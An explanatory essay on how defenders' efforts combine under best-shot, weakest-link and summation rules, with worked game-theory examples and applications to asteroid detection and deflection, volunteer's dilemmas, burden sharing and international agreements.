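# Best-Shot, Weakest-Link and Summation Tasks in the Defense of Civilization

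## Defense as a public good, and three ways contributions combine

Best shot, weakest link and summation are three ways that separate defenders' efforts combine into shared protection. Everyone's safety depends on the most capable defender under best shot, on the least careful one under weakest link, and on the total of all defenders' efforts under summation. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the three together in 1983, and researchers now use them in work on alliances, epidemics, computer networks and asteroids. Which of the three applies determines who has a reason to do the work, who can leave it to others, and how much harm results when one defender does nothing.

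### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. Defense is the textbook case. An air-defense battery outside a city protects both the household that paid for it and the household next door that did not, since a missile it shoots down hits neither. Protecting the second household does not make the first any less safe. Because the second household is protected either way, it has little incentive to pay. Economists call it free riding when people enjoy a public good but leave others to pay for it, and if enough people do this, the battery is never built.

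Within a country, the usual remedy for free riding is compulsion. The economist Scott Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that a state can tax its citizens, conscript them and jail those who evade taxes or the draft. Without those powers, in his view, free riding would prevent national defense altogether. Nobody holds such powers over states, so a defense that covers the whole world depends on volunteers, most of them governments.

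Suppose ten households live in a valley exposed to raids, and a watchtower would cost 6 to build and be worth 4 to each household. A household that built it alone would lose 2, so if nobody else is building, nobody starts. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no defender gains by changing only its own choice. But the tower would be worth 40 to the valley as a whole, so the households together forgo a net benefit of 34. Building it is the social optimum, meaning the effort levels that maximize everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs.

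Suppose one of the households is rich, has more to lose, and values the tower at 7. It builds alone, the other nine ride free, and the valley is safe. Barrett, in the same International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, makes this distinction for any good that is either supplied or not. If the largest single benefit exceeds the cost, somebody will probably supply the good. If only the sum of the benefits exceeds the cost, no country will act alone, though he expects that countries can often still coordinate. Free riding therefore doesn't always lead to poor protection.

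### Hirshleifer's three rules

The watchtower is a single lump, so it doesn't show how much protection defenders get when each contributes a different amount. Before Hirshleifer, the standard approach in the theory of public goods was to add the contributions up. He recognized that protection could instead depend on the smallest contribution or the largest. He used the term "social composition function" for the rule that turns individual contributions into the level of protection everyone gets. A plainer name is the aggregation rule.

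*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells his illustration of the minimum, a low-lying island ringed by a dike. Each islander builds the stretch along their own land. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody, so the islanders' safety depends only on the height of that stretch, and any extra height elsewhere is wasted.

He illustrated the maximum with missile defense. Several batteries ring a city and fire at one incoming nuclear missile. If any battery hits, the city survives, and a second hit adds nothing. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, 2015) describes the same structure with an asteroid instead of a missile.

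The contributions of n defenders are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and F is the resulting level of protection. The table shows the three rules and the value of F each gives when three defenders contribute 2, 5 and 9.

| Rule | Formula | F from 2, 5 and 9 | Where one more unit of effort helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 16 | Anywhere: F rises to 17 |
| Weakest link | F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 2 | Only at the defender contributing 2: F rises to 3 |
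| Best shot | F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 9 | Only at the defender contributing 9: F rises to 10 |

The incentives follow from the last column. Under summation, a unit of effort does the same good whoever supplies it, but under best-shot and weakest-link, almost all defenders could add a little effort at any given moment without changing the outcome.

How contributions combine depends on how the defenders arrange their work, so a flood is not always a weakest-link problem, nor a missile attack always a best-shot one. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), by the economist Hal Varian, illustrates this with a city besieged by the same enemy in three cases. If the defense depends on the overall strength of one wall, and every builder adds to that strength, the efforts sum. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over the lowest point, the minimum counts. If the city has several walls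 and only the highest one matters, the maximum counts.

The dike is also an imperfect example of a weakest-link good. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out that a worried islander can build a dike all the way around their own land, including the side facing the neighbor. In Brooks's example, two people split a square island down the middle, so each has a seafront equal to two sides of the square. The worried owner builds three sides, counting the inner boundary, and stays dry whatever the neighbor does. If the neighbor then wants protection too, they can use the inner dike and build only the other two sides. Together they have built five sides where a shared ring would have taken four, but the worried owner no longer depends on the weakest link.

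Brooks concludes that the island is a poor example of the concept that economists built on it. His objection counts more against the example than against the rule. The smallest contribution determines the outcome only when defenders cannot afford to wall themselves off from each other's failures, and whether they can has to be checked for each real threat.

Pure cases may also be less common than intermediate ones. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a range between the sum and the minimum by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Giving every contribution a weight of one produces the sum, while giving weight only to the smallest produces the minimum. Arce and Sandler argue that international problems more often take the milder weaker-link and better-shot forms, in which the smallest or the largest contribution, respectively,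 counts most but the others also count.

Even so, the three pure rules have proved useful in the study of defense. Sandler (2006) applies them to burden sharing in alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and finds that changing the rule can greatly change which policy makes sense. Hirshleifer, who had written about disasters for the RAND Corporation in 1963, thought that the minimum rule helped to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior, since people can no longer get protection for free by shirking when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

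Readers from international policy will know the terms Barrett uses in *Why cooperate?* (2007). He calls best shot "single best effort" and summation "aggregate effort", and he also uses "weakest link". Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, describes these as a spectrum from goods that need one country to goods that need them all. Barrett adds two more types, and AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his table with examples of each. Mutual restraint covers goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Coordination covers goods that need only a common choice, such as a standard for measuring time.

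### A model with ten defenders

To compare the rules fairly, one needs a setting in which everything except the rule stays fixed. Varian's paper supplies it. He had computer systems in mind, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators, but nothing in the mathematics is specific to computers. Each defender i receives

v × P(F) − c × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is defender i's effort, and c is the cost per unit of effort. F is the level of protection that the aggregation rule produces from everyone's efforts, P(F) is the probability that the defense succeeds given F, and v is the value of success to the defender. The defender's payoff is the value of success times its probability, minus the cost of the defender's own effort. The difficulty is that each defender alone bears the cost of effort that changes everyone's chance of being safe.

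Varian lets v and c differ between defenders, and asks of P only that it rise with F and rise more and more slowly. For worked examples it helps to pick one curve and one set of numbers:

- P(F) = 1 − exp(−F), where exp is the exponential function
- n = 10 defenders, all alike
- v = 4 and c = 1

With no protection, the defense is certain to fail. At F = 1 it succeeds 63 percent of the time, at F = 2 about 86 percent, and at F = 3 about 95 percent. Each further unit removes 63 percent of the remaining risk, so the first units add much more safety than later ones. This curve is common in security research. For example, *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), on incentives to invest in computer security, models the risk to a weakest-link network as exp(−min x), where an attacker gets in through the least protected machine.

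A lone defender keeps adding effort as long as the next small amount is worth more than it costs. The gain per unit of effort is v times the slope of P, or 4 × exp(−F), and the cost is 1. The two are equal when exp(−F) = 1/4, at F = ln 4 (about 1.39), where the defense succeeds 75 percent of the time. In general, a lone defender stops when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v, and does not start if v is below c.

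A v of 4 is far too low for a threat to civilization and is used only to keep the arithmetic readable. Effort rises much more slowly than v. A lone defender that valued success at 1,000 times the cost of a unit of effort would put in about 6.9 units, five times as much as before, and would accept a 0.1 percent chance of failure.

In equilibrium, each of the ten defenders weighs its own benefit, 4 × P(F), against its own effort. The social optimum is the set of efforts that best balances the benefit to all ten, 40 × P(F), against their total effort. The gap between the two depends on the rule for combining contributions, and under one of the three rules they coincide.

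The probability curve P(F) can also be read as the chance that a single flood of unknown height stays below F. The same flood reaches every stretch of dike, so the island stays dry if the flood is lower than the lowest stretch, which makes the minimum the right rule. The maximum is the right rule for missile batteries if the incoming missile's difficulty is the same for every battery, so that a missile that gets past the best battery would have got past the rest as well.

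Suppose instead that the batteries miss independently. A battery with effort xᵢ misses with probability exp(−xᵢ), so the probability that all of them miss is the product, exp(−(x₁ + … + xₙ)), which is the summation formula. Hirshleifer's own example of best shot becomes summation once the batteries fail for unrelated reasons. Calling a task best shot is therefore a fairly strong claim, because it means that a second defender adds nothing to the first, even as a backup.

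The standard version of the model assumes that defenders are identical, that they choose at the same moment, and that the threat does not react to what they do. The last assumption holds for a flood, but an intelligent attacker can look for the low stretch of dike.

### One guardian or many defenders

The guardian and the plural shield are opposite extremes in organizing a worldwide defense. A guardian is a single defender, human-run or AI, responsible for a whole task worldwide. A plural shield consists of many defenders with separate owners and separate decisions, whose protection combines. They differ in who decides, so a hundred stations under one agency's command are still a guardian, but they would be a plural shield if a separate agency ran each station.

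The aggregation rule describes how efforts combine, but it does not by itself determine which tasks need only one guardian and which need several. A best-shot task seems to call for funding one defender rather than ten, and a weakest-link task seems to call for putting someone in charge of the whole chain. Two facts about the defenders matter just as much as the rule. The first is what a guardian cares about. A guardian that counts only its own benefit of 4 stops at the same 75 percent as the lone defender above, however many others depend on it. The second is whether the guardian itself can fail, through error, capture or a change of purpose. Varian's formula leaves out this possibility, because in it a defender's extra effort may add nothing but never makes anyone less safe.

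## Tasks that one capable defender can carry out

In a best-shot task, everyone's safety depends on the largest effort made by any one defender. If none of the model's ten defenders is working, any one of them gains by starting, and it stops where a lone defender would, at ln 4, or about 1.39 units, with a 75 percent chance of success. The others then have no reason to join in. A second defender that put in 1 unit would waste it, because 1 is less than 1.39. To improve protection, it would have to exceed the first defender's whole effort. In equilibrium, therefore, one defender works and nine free ride. The worker ends up with 1.61 (a benefit of 3 minus 1.39 for its effort), and each free rider gets 3.

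In the social optimum, too, one defender works and nine do nothing, because any effort below the maximum is wasted. But that defender puts in ln 40, or about 3.69 units, and the defense succeeds 97.5 percent of the time. The shortfall therefore comes from the working defender stopping too early, not from the other nine being idle. It stops at 1.39 units because it counts only its own tenth of the benefit. Going on to 3.69 would take another 2.30 units of effort and bring it only 0.90 in extra safety, although the other nine would together gain 8.10.

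How much this matters depends on the stakes. If each defender valued success at 1,000 instead of 4, a lone defender would reach a 99.9 percent chance of success, and the optimum would be 99.99 percent. The missing effort is still 2.30 units, but at these stakes it would raise the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A defender with enough to lose therefore comes close to the optimum alone, although the tenfold difference in the remaining risk still matters if everyone's life depends on success.

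### The wrong defender may do the work

When the defenders are identical, it makes no difference which one works. Suppose instead that one values success at 4 and the other at 5. Working alone, the second would supply ln 5, about 1.61 units, and the defense would succeed 80 percent of the time. Either one working alone is an equilibrium, but their total payoff is higher if the second does the work (5.59 against 5.36). If the first is already supplying its 1.39 units, however, the second gets 3.75 by doing nothing and only 2.39 by taking over, so it does nothing.

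Under summation, the second defender could add 0.22 units to the first one's 1.39 and gain extra safety worth 0.25 units to it. The first would then cut back by 0.22, the second would make up the difference, and this would repeat until the second was providing everything. Under best shot, the second defender cannot top up the first one's contribution, so it would have to provide the full 1.61 units itself to gain the same five percentage points of protection.

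Best-shot tasks can have more than one equilibrium. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, finds that public goods of the better-shot kind typically have several. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to summation, with the defender that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost doing all the work in equilibrium. The two rules do share the same optimum, but his description fits only one of the possible best-shot equilibria. An inferior equilibrium can also be hard to leave. In the example, the defender that cares more leaves the work to the defender with a value of 4 until its own value reaches about 14.8, nearly four times as much.

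The order of moves can decide which equilibrium occurs. Varian shows that a defender able to commit itself first will often commit to doing nothing. If the defender with a value of 5 moves first, it can leave the work to the other, who will then do it for its own sake, and both get 75 percent protection. If the defender with a value of 4 moves first, it can do the same, and both get 80 percent. The defender that cares less should therefore move first if the aim is the most protection. However, the defender that cares most doesn't always have the lowest costs. The optimum is for the lowest-cost defender to do the work, but Varian points out that even under summation a higher-cost defender with more to lose may end up doing it.

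Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is worse under best shot than under summation. The example of ten identical defenders doesn't show this because it assumes a constant cost per unit, which gives 1.39 in equilibrium and 3.69 at the optimum under both rules. The difference appears when each additional unit costs a defender more than the last, as it might for a space agency that has already assigned its best engineers. Suppose that x units cost a defender x²/2. Under summation, each of the ten supplies a small amount at low cost, and the total is 2.70, or 60 percent of the optimum of 4.49. Under best shot, small contributions do not add up, so one defender has to supply all the effort that counts, at a rising cost per unit. It stops at 1.20, or 45 percent of the optimum of 2.70. The defense then succeeds 70 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent under summation. However, Econ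 Focus reports that in laboratory versions of these games, people contributed more under every rule than simple theory predicts.

### When everyone waits for someone else

So far one defender has always done the job, but the model doesn't determine which one. If the defenders cannot consult each other, each may assume that another will act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann reduced this problem to a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n defenders either does the job or stays idle. Here c is the cost to a defender of doing the whole job. If at least one defender does it, everybody gets a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody does, everybody gets nothing.

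Acting is the better choice if nobody else acts, and waiting is the better choice if somebody does, so neither is best in all circumstances. Since the defenders are alike, one can look for an equilibrium in which each stays idle with the same probability q. A defender that acts gets b − c for certain. A defender that waits gets b unless all n − 1 others are waiting too, which is worth b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. Defenders will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same, so

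qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, which means q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the job costs a tenth of what it is worth to each defender, the results are as follows.

| Number of defenders | Chance that a given defender acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding defenders makes the group less safe, because each one relies more on the rest. Diekmann links this to what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called diffusion of responsibility, in which bystanders to an emergency feel less obliged to help when others are present. *Let George Do It* notes that this is the game's only equilibrium in which everybody behaves alike.

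The same equilibrium also wastes effort. With ten defenders, two or more do the job about 70 percent of the time, when one would be enough. Each defender's average payoff is b − c, the same as if it did the job itself, so it gains nothing from having nine partners.

High stakes make inaction less likely. The chance that nobody acts never exceeds c/b, however large the group. If the job is worth a thousand times its cost to each of ten defenders, all of them stay idle less than 0.05 percent of the time. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes that increasing the damage from failure makes somebody more likely to volunteer. The dilemma is most serious for moderate threats, where the cost of acting is a noticeable fraction of what any one defender stands to lose. Governments can also talk to each other and wait to see whether another has started, so for them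 Diekmann's formula is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### One success can take several attempts

A task that needs only one success may still need more than one attempt. Suppose a single attempt works 30 percent of the time. Five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so at least one works 83 percent of the time. Hirshleifer associated best shot with an overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort has some chance of securing. If those chances are independent, each extra effort raises the chance of success, as it did for the missile batteries.

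Each further attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The first adds 30 percentage points, the second 21, the fifth about 7 and the tenth about 1. If success is worth 20 times the cost of an attempt, six attempts are worth making, and if it is worth 100 times the cost, ten are. The same reasoning also applies to vaccine development and technical AI safety research, where nobody can be sure in advance which approach will work.

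Having more time can save money. If defenders can make the attempts one after another and stop at the first success, five possible attempts still give an 83 percent chance of success, but on average only 2.8 of them take place. If the deadline is so near that all five must start at once, somebody has to pay for all five.

The calculation depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose all five designs rest on the same assumption about the target, and there is an even chance that it is false. If it is false, every attempt fails, and if it is true, each attempt has a 60 percent chance of working. A single attempt still has a 30 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds is now only 49 percent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables several defenders at once. Several attempts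 do not require several owners, since a single agency can launch five spacecraft, but spacecraft from one design team are more likely to share a mistake than those from separate teams.

### Asteroid deflection

Asteroid defense is the standard example of a best-shot task at the scale of civilization. In a commentary for the policy magazine Resources after the Bali climate conference, Barrett asked readers to imagine learning that a massive asteroid would hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity, while engineers knew several ways to change its orbit. A single best effort would be enough. Barrett thought that the money would certainly be found, and that one country would have reason to pay for everything without international cooperation. The only real constraint, in his view, would be whether the deflection was technically possible.

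The model supports him under those assumptions. If a country's whole population would otherwise die, its own benefit from stopping the asteroid far exceeds any plausible cost, and a lone defender comes close to the optimum. But in the thought experiment, somebody has already found the asteroid, its course is certain, and it is large enough to kill everyone. Most of the practical difficulty comes before those facts are known.

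It also concerns giant asteroids, which are rare. Barrett himself told Econ Focus that medium-sized asteroids pose a much bigger risk because there are more of them. The object that exploded over Siberia in 1908 was roughly 60 meters across. The one that exploded over Russia in 2013 measured about 20 meters, surprised astronomers, damaged thousands of buildings in six cities and injured as many as 1,500 people. An asteroid of that size threatens one region. The volunteer's dilemma is hardest to dismiss in this case, because the country underneath has a strong reason to pay but may have no suitable rocket, while a country that has one may have little at stake.

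There is encouraging evidence that a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 meters in diameter that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Telescopes showed that the collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes. The European Space Agency (ESA) then sent a spacecraft called Hera to inspect the damage. According to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), Hera arrived in November 2026 and found that a stadium-sized crater had flattened one face of the asteroid, while other regions looked unchanged.

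One agency could move an asteroid on its own, as the best-shot description requires. It did so once, with a target and date it had chosen. Before Hera arrived, scientists had thought that Dimorphos might have a huge crater, a new shape or no visible change, and the images showed some of each. Engineers who are that unsure how an asteroid will respond to an impact have good reason to plan more than one attempt, but a two-year journey uses up much of the time available for a second.

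#### Finding the asteroids

An asteroid has to be found before anyone can deflect it, and the search, unlike the deflection, depends on many observers. One telescope is enough to discover a given asteroid, but each telescope covers only part of the sky, so the catalogue grows with everyone's observations. ESA counted 43,227 near-Earth asteroids in the catalogue in early December 2026. Astronomers had added 2,698 objects since January, a few hundred fewer than in the previous year.

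The United States pays for much of this work, but for years it paid very little. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* recounts that a 2005 law gave NASA a search target to meet by 2020. For the next five years the agency had less than $4 million a year for the search, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff. Funding began to grow in 2010 and eventually reached $150 million a year, 40 times the 2009 level, but by then NASA could no longer meet the 2020 deadline.

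Most of NASA's current planetary defense money goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope it is building to find near-Earth objects. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defense in fiscal 2024, including $255.7 million for NEO Surveyor. The planned total rises to $346.3 million in fiscal 2027, then drops to $81.0 million in 2028, once the main work on the telescope is over. NASA's other planetary defense work costs about $40 million a year.

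The telescope has had strong political protection. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent but still requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, and Congress gave it $300 million (Kiraly 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). That was a little over 1 percent of NASA's regular budget of $24.44 billion. For fiscal 2027, the White House again proposed cuts, this time of 23 percent to NASA and 46 percent to its science. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) counted 53 missions that would probably end, not including NEO Surveyor. The planetary science division, which also pays for the rest of planetary defense, would lose 26 percent, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

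In May a congressional committee backed $283.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope to keep its launch on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). But by late November the 2027 funding was still unsettled. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) describes the requests that the White House had just sent to Congress for the next stopgap bill. The telescope was still under construction in late October, when NASA (2026) announced progress on its sunshade.

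#### The warning about 2024 YR4

On January 27, 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1 percent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, through which observatories and space agencies share their findings, sent a formal warning to the United Nations' space office. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) notes that this was the first real use of a procedure that had existed for more than a decade.

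By late February 2025, many observers, mostly using telescopes on the ground, had together brought the chance of an Earth impact in 2032 down to practically zero. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, puts the asteroid's diameter at about 61 meters, close to that of the 1908 object. A small chance remained that it would hit the Moon instead, until one exceptionally capable telescope, the James Webb Space Telescope, measured its position in February 2026. Those measurements rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

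The agencies cooperated quickly, but the episode is weak evidence of whether a country would have paid for a deflection, because measurement resolved the problem first. A 1 percent chance of a local disaster gives a much weaker incentive than the certain extinction in Barrett's example. On a simple calculation of expected losses, a government that would spend $50 billion to prevent a sure strike on one of its cities would spend only $500 million against a 1 percent chance. At that stage, the possible impact points may also lie in several countries, each hoping that another will pay.

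Barrett's prediction still holds up fairly well. The United States has paid for the main deflection test and the main search telescope, although about 96 percent of the people who benefit live elsewhere, and Europe has added a mission of its own. But the record does not support his confidence that incentives take care of everything except technology. If the US government counts only its own citizens, it ignores most of the lives its telescope protects, and one would expect it to start late and stop early. The years of funding below $4 million fit that expectation.

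### Getting one defender to do enough

Naming a responsible provider is the easiest remedy. It ends the volunteer's dilemma at once, since the others know they can stand down and the provider knows nobody else will step in. It can also keep the job from going to the wrong defender, if whoever does the naming picks the one with the lowest costs. Arce and Sandler find that leadership and suitable institutions lead to more cooperation on better-shot goods. But a named provider that has to fund the work itself still stops at 75 percent. The 2005 law clearly named NASA, but the funding took years to follow.

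Sharing the cost keeps the provider from stopping too early. Suppose each of the ten defenders pays a tenth of what the provider spends. A unit of effort now costs the provider 0.1 instead of 1, so it adds effort until 4 × exp(−x) = 0.1, which is at x = ln 40, the social optimum. Each defender pays 0.37 and nets 3.53. Before, the provider netted 1.61 and the free riders 3, so all ten are better off.

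Each member would still be tempted to leave. If one leaves and the other nine split the bill evenly, the provider stops at ln 36 and the defense succeeds 97.2 percent of the time. The one that left pays nothing and gets 3.89, compared with 3.53 as a member. Because members can now free ride on the funding instead of the work, they need some way of holding each other to their shares.

Varian instead considers fining the defender with the lowest costs if the defense fails. The fine equals everybody else's losses, so the defender takes those losses into account when choosing its effort. With ten defenders, the fine would be 36. A court might impose such a fine on a software company, but nobody could impose one on a government after an asteroid strike.

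A prize of 36, paid only if the defense works, would also lead the provider to choose ln 40, but that is an extravagant amount to pay for effort that costs 3.69. Prizes make more sense when the outcome is uncertain and the sponsor cannot tell which contender is best. In the earlier example, each attempt works 30 percent of the time. If five contenders each make one attempt and the successful ones draw lots for a single prize, each has a 16.6 percent chance of winning it. A prize of about six times the cost of an attempt is then just enough for all five to break even, while a sixth contender would expect to lose money. The sponsor gets an 83 percent chance of success and pays nothing if everyone fails.

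A prize works only if the sponsor can recognize a success. That is easy in the search for asteroids, where the prize could go to the first person to report an object that is later confirmed. It is harder for deflection, because in most years no asteroid needs deflecting, so the prize would have to reward a demonstration on a harmless one.

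## Tasks that fail if any one defender fails

In a weakest-link task, everyone's safety depends on the smallest effort any defender makes. A defender who does nothing is as exposed as everyone else, so there is no temptation to free ride. Suppose nine of the model's ten defenders each put in 1 unit. If the tenth puts in nothing, all ten have zero protection. The tenth gains by matching the others, because up to 1 unit the added protection is worth more to it than the effort. It gains nothing by putting in more than 1 unit, because the others' effort still limits protection to that level. All ten putting in 1 unit is therefore an equilibrium.

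The same reasoning works for any common level from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.39 units. Above that, each defender would rather cut back. The possible outcomes range from no protection to a 75 percent chance of success. All ten defenders prefer the highest level, where each gets 1.61, to the lowest, where each gets nothing.

The highest equilibrium is also the social optimum. Raising protection by one unit takes a unit of effort from each of the ten defenders, so the group weighs 40 × P(F) against 10 × F. Both amounts are ten times what a lone defender weighs, so the same F is best for both. Varian proves that this holds for any number of identical defenders.

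But even when everybody cooperates, the optimal chance of success is lower under weakest link than under the other two rules. Under summation or best shot, 3.69 units of effort in total give a 97.5 percent chance. Under weakest link, a 75 percent chance takes 13.9 units, because all ten stretches of the dike need building, and a higher chance is not worth the extra effort.

### Mistrust and hidden costs

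A defender that expects the others to do little will do little itself, and if all of them expect this, their expectations will prove correct. Suppose each of ten defenders must choose between contributing 1.39 units of effort and contributing nothing. Contributing brings a defender a benefit of 3 units if everyone else contributes too, and is wasted if even one does not. Contributing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 46 percent chance that all nine others will do so. If a defender thinks the others are equally reliable and decide independently, it has to be about 92 percent sure of each one. With 99 others, it has to be 99.2 percent sure of each.

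Acting in turn solves this problem if each defender can see what the earlier ones have done. The last defender will match the others up to 1.39 units, because doing less would leave it worse off. Each earlier defender can count on those after it to do the same, so the first can safely start with 1.39. Varian shows that the best equilibrium is then the only one, and notes that Hirshleifer used this argument to justify treating it as the reasonable outcome.

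Even defenders that expect the best of each other can do too little if they don't know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011) study this problem in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, with the example of two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy. In one version, protection G is worth G − G²/2 to each defender. Each defender knows only its own cost per unit, which lies between 0 and 1 and is below 0.25 for half of all defenders. A defender with a cost of 0.25 would like protection of 0.75. But if two such defenders are paired, each supplies only 0.5 in the best equilibrium, because its partner might have had higher costs and supplied less. Average protection across all pairs is a third, but it would be a half if defenders knew each other's costs. With three defenders whose costs are drawn in the same way, the only equilibrium is for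 none of them to supply any protection.

The defenders can remedy this by telling each other their exact costs. Barbieri and Malueg find that honesty is then an equilibrium, because a defender that exaggerates its cost risks getting less protection than it wants. If secrecy limits the defenders to a rough signal of whether their costs are likely to be low, honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

### Unselfish behavior in disasters

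Hirshleifer explained unselfish behavior in disasters by arguing that shirking is too dangerous when everyone's survival may depend on each person. This holds only if each person's effort is critical, which Brooks doubts for several supposed weakest-link tasks. He points out that in the First World War an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing. In the Second World War, Atlantic convoys left behind ships with engine trouble. If a community in a disaster can likewise cover for or do without someone who runs away, that person's effort matters less than the theory requires.

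There are other reasons to doubt Hirshleifer's argument. The weakest-link rule gives people a reason to match each other, which in a panic means that everybody runs. Much of the help people give in a disaster is also not weakest-link work. One rescuer may be enough to pull a stranger out of a collapsed house, which makes the rescue a volunteer's dilemma, and the theory predicts that bystanders in that situation will sometimes wait for each other. The argument probably explains why people stay at their posts better than it explains their kindness to strangers.

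### One defender that cares less

If one of the ten defenders values success at 1.5 instead of 4, that defender stops at ln 1.5, or about 0.41 units of effort. Extra effort by the others would add nothing, so they stop there too, and even in the best equilibrium the defense succeeds only 33 percent of the time. The optimum barely changes, because success is now worth 37.5 to the group instead of 40. The best common effort is ln 3.75, or about 1.32 units, which gives a 73 percent chance of success.

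Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum would leave the weak defender 0.32 worse off and each of the other nine 0.68 better off. The weak defender puts in exactly as much effort as it would if it lived alone, so it is not free riding, but it ignores what its stretch of the dike is worth to its neighbors. If it valued success at less than 1, the cost of a unit of effort, it would not build at all, and protection would fall to zero for all ten.

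In a weakest-link task, adding defenders tends to make the defense less reliable. Varian considers defenders that value success equally but have different costs, drawn at random. The highest cost determines protection, and it is likely to be higher when there are more defenders. If costs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and every defender values success at 4, the average chance of success in the best equilibrium is 75 percent with one defender, 71 percent with two, 65 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. At the optimum, which depends on the average cost, it stays at 75 percent. In a summation task, the lowest cost determines protection, so adding defenders makes the defense more reliable.

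Complete failures do more damage than high costs. If each defender independently has a 1 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to do anything, a group of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such defender. For 192 defenders, roughly the number of states in the world, the chance is 85 percent.

### Money, help in kind and minimum standards

The other nine could cover the weak defender's loss of 0.32 by paying about 0.04 each, and each would still be 0.65 better off. But the payment has to depend on the work. In this model a defender's valuation of success is fixed, so if the payment is unconditional, the weak defender keeps the money and still stops at 0.41 units.

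Unconditional gifts can work if a richer defender wants more protection. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, summarize research by Simon Vicary (1990), Vicary and Todd Sandler (2002), and others, which found that when defenders' preferences differ enough, a gift of money can raise the weakest one's effort so much that the giver gains too. The case for giving money is stronger if the recipient can do the work more cheaply than the giver.

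Often it cannot. Suppose the weak defender wants protection as much as anyone but lacks the skills, so that each unit of effort costs it 8. Supplying 1.28 units would cost it about 10, while its neighbors could do the same work for 1.28. It is then much better for the neighbors to help in kind. The nine can build the weak defender's stretch themselves and split the cost. Each then wants protection of ln 3.6, or 1.28 units, and gets a net benefit of 1.47 instead of nothing.

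But help in kind brings back free riding. Efforts on the weak stretch add up, so each of the nine would prefer that the others help. Caparrós and Finus note that such help basically turns a weakest-link task into a summation task. If only one defender helps, it supplies the effort on two stretches and stops at ln 2 on each, where the defense succeeds half the time. The helper ends up with a payoff of 0.61, and the other eight get 1.31 each.

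A minimum standard is another remedy. Among ten identical defenders, a standard of 1.39 units needs no enforcement, because each defender knows what to expect from the others and gains nothing by breaking the standard if it expects them to comply. If one defender is weak, a standard of 1.32 units has to come with a payment or a penalty, because the weak defender saves 0.32 by returning to its preferred level.

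Courts can impose the penalty, but the form of liability matters. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a level of due care, and only those who fell short of it pay. Varian finds that in a weakest-link task a negligence rule can bring about the optimum, while strict liability in general cannot. Under strict liability, a defender that will be fully compensated for any failure has no reason to make an effort of its own. This does no harm under summation, because the defender with the lowest cost should do all the work anyway, but a weakest-link defense fails if even one defender makes no effort.

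A negligence rule keeps everybody at risk. If the court sets due care at the optimum, a defender that expects the others to meet this standard gains nothing by exceeding it. If it falls short, it becomes liable for everyone else's losses, so it meets the standard too. Worse equilibria still exist, as Varian acknowledges, but the legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim for.

The rule would bind governments only if they consented to it. In the example with one weak defender, that defender would owe the others 36 if it fell short and the defense failed. It would certainly comply, but it would end up with −0.22, which is worse than having no defense. A government in that position would not sign such a treaty unless the others paid it to.

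### Which agreements last

Caparrós and Finus examine when governments would keep to an agreement that nobody can force them to join. Each government first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

If all defenders are alike, they don't need an agreement, as long as they trust each other enough to reach the best equilibrium (large groups in laboratory experiments often do not). If they differ and don't pay each other, no agreement that raises protection is stable, because it would have to include the defender that wants the least protection, and that defender is better off outside it. If they can pay each other, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises protection and makes everyone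 better off.

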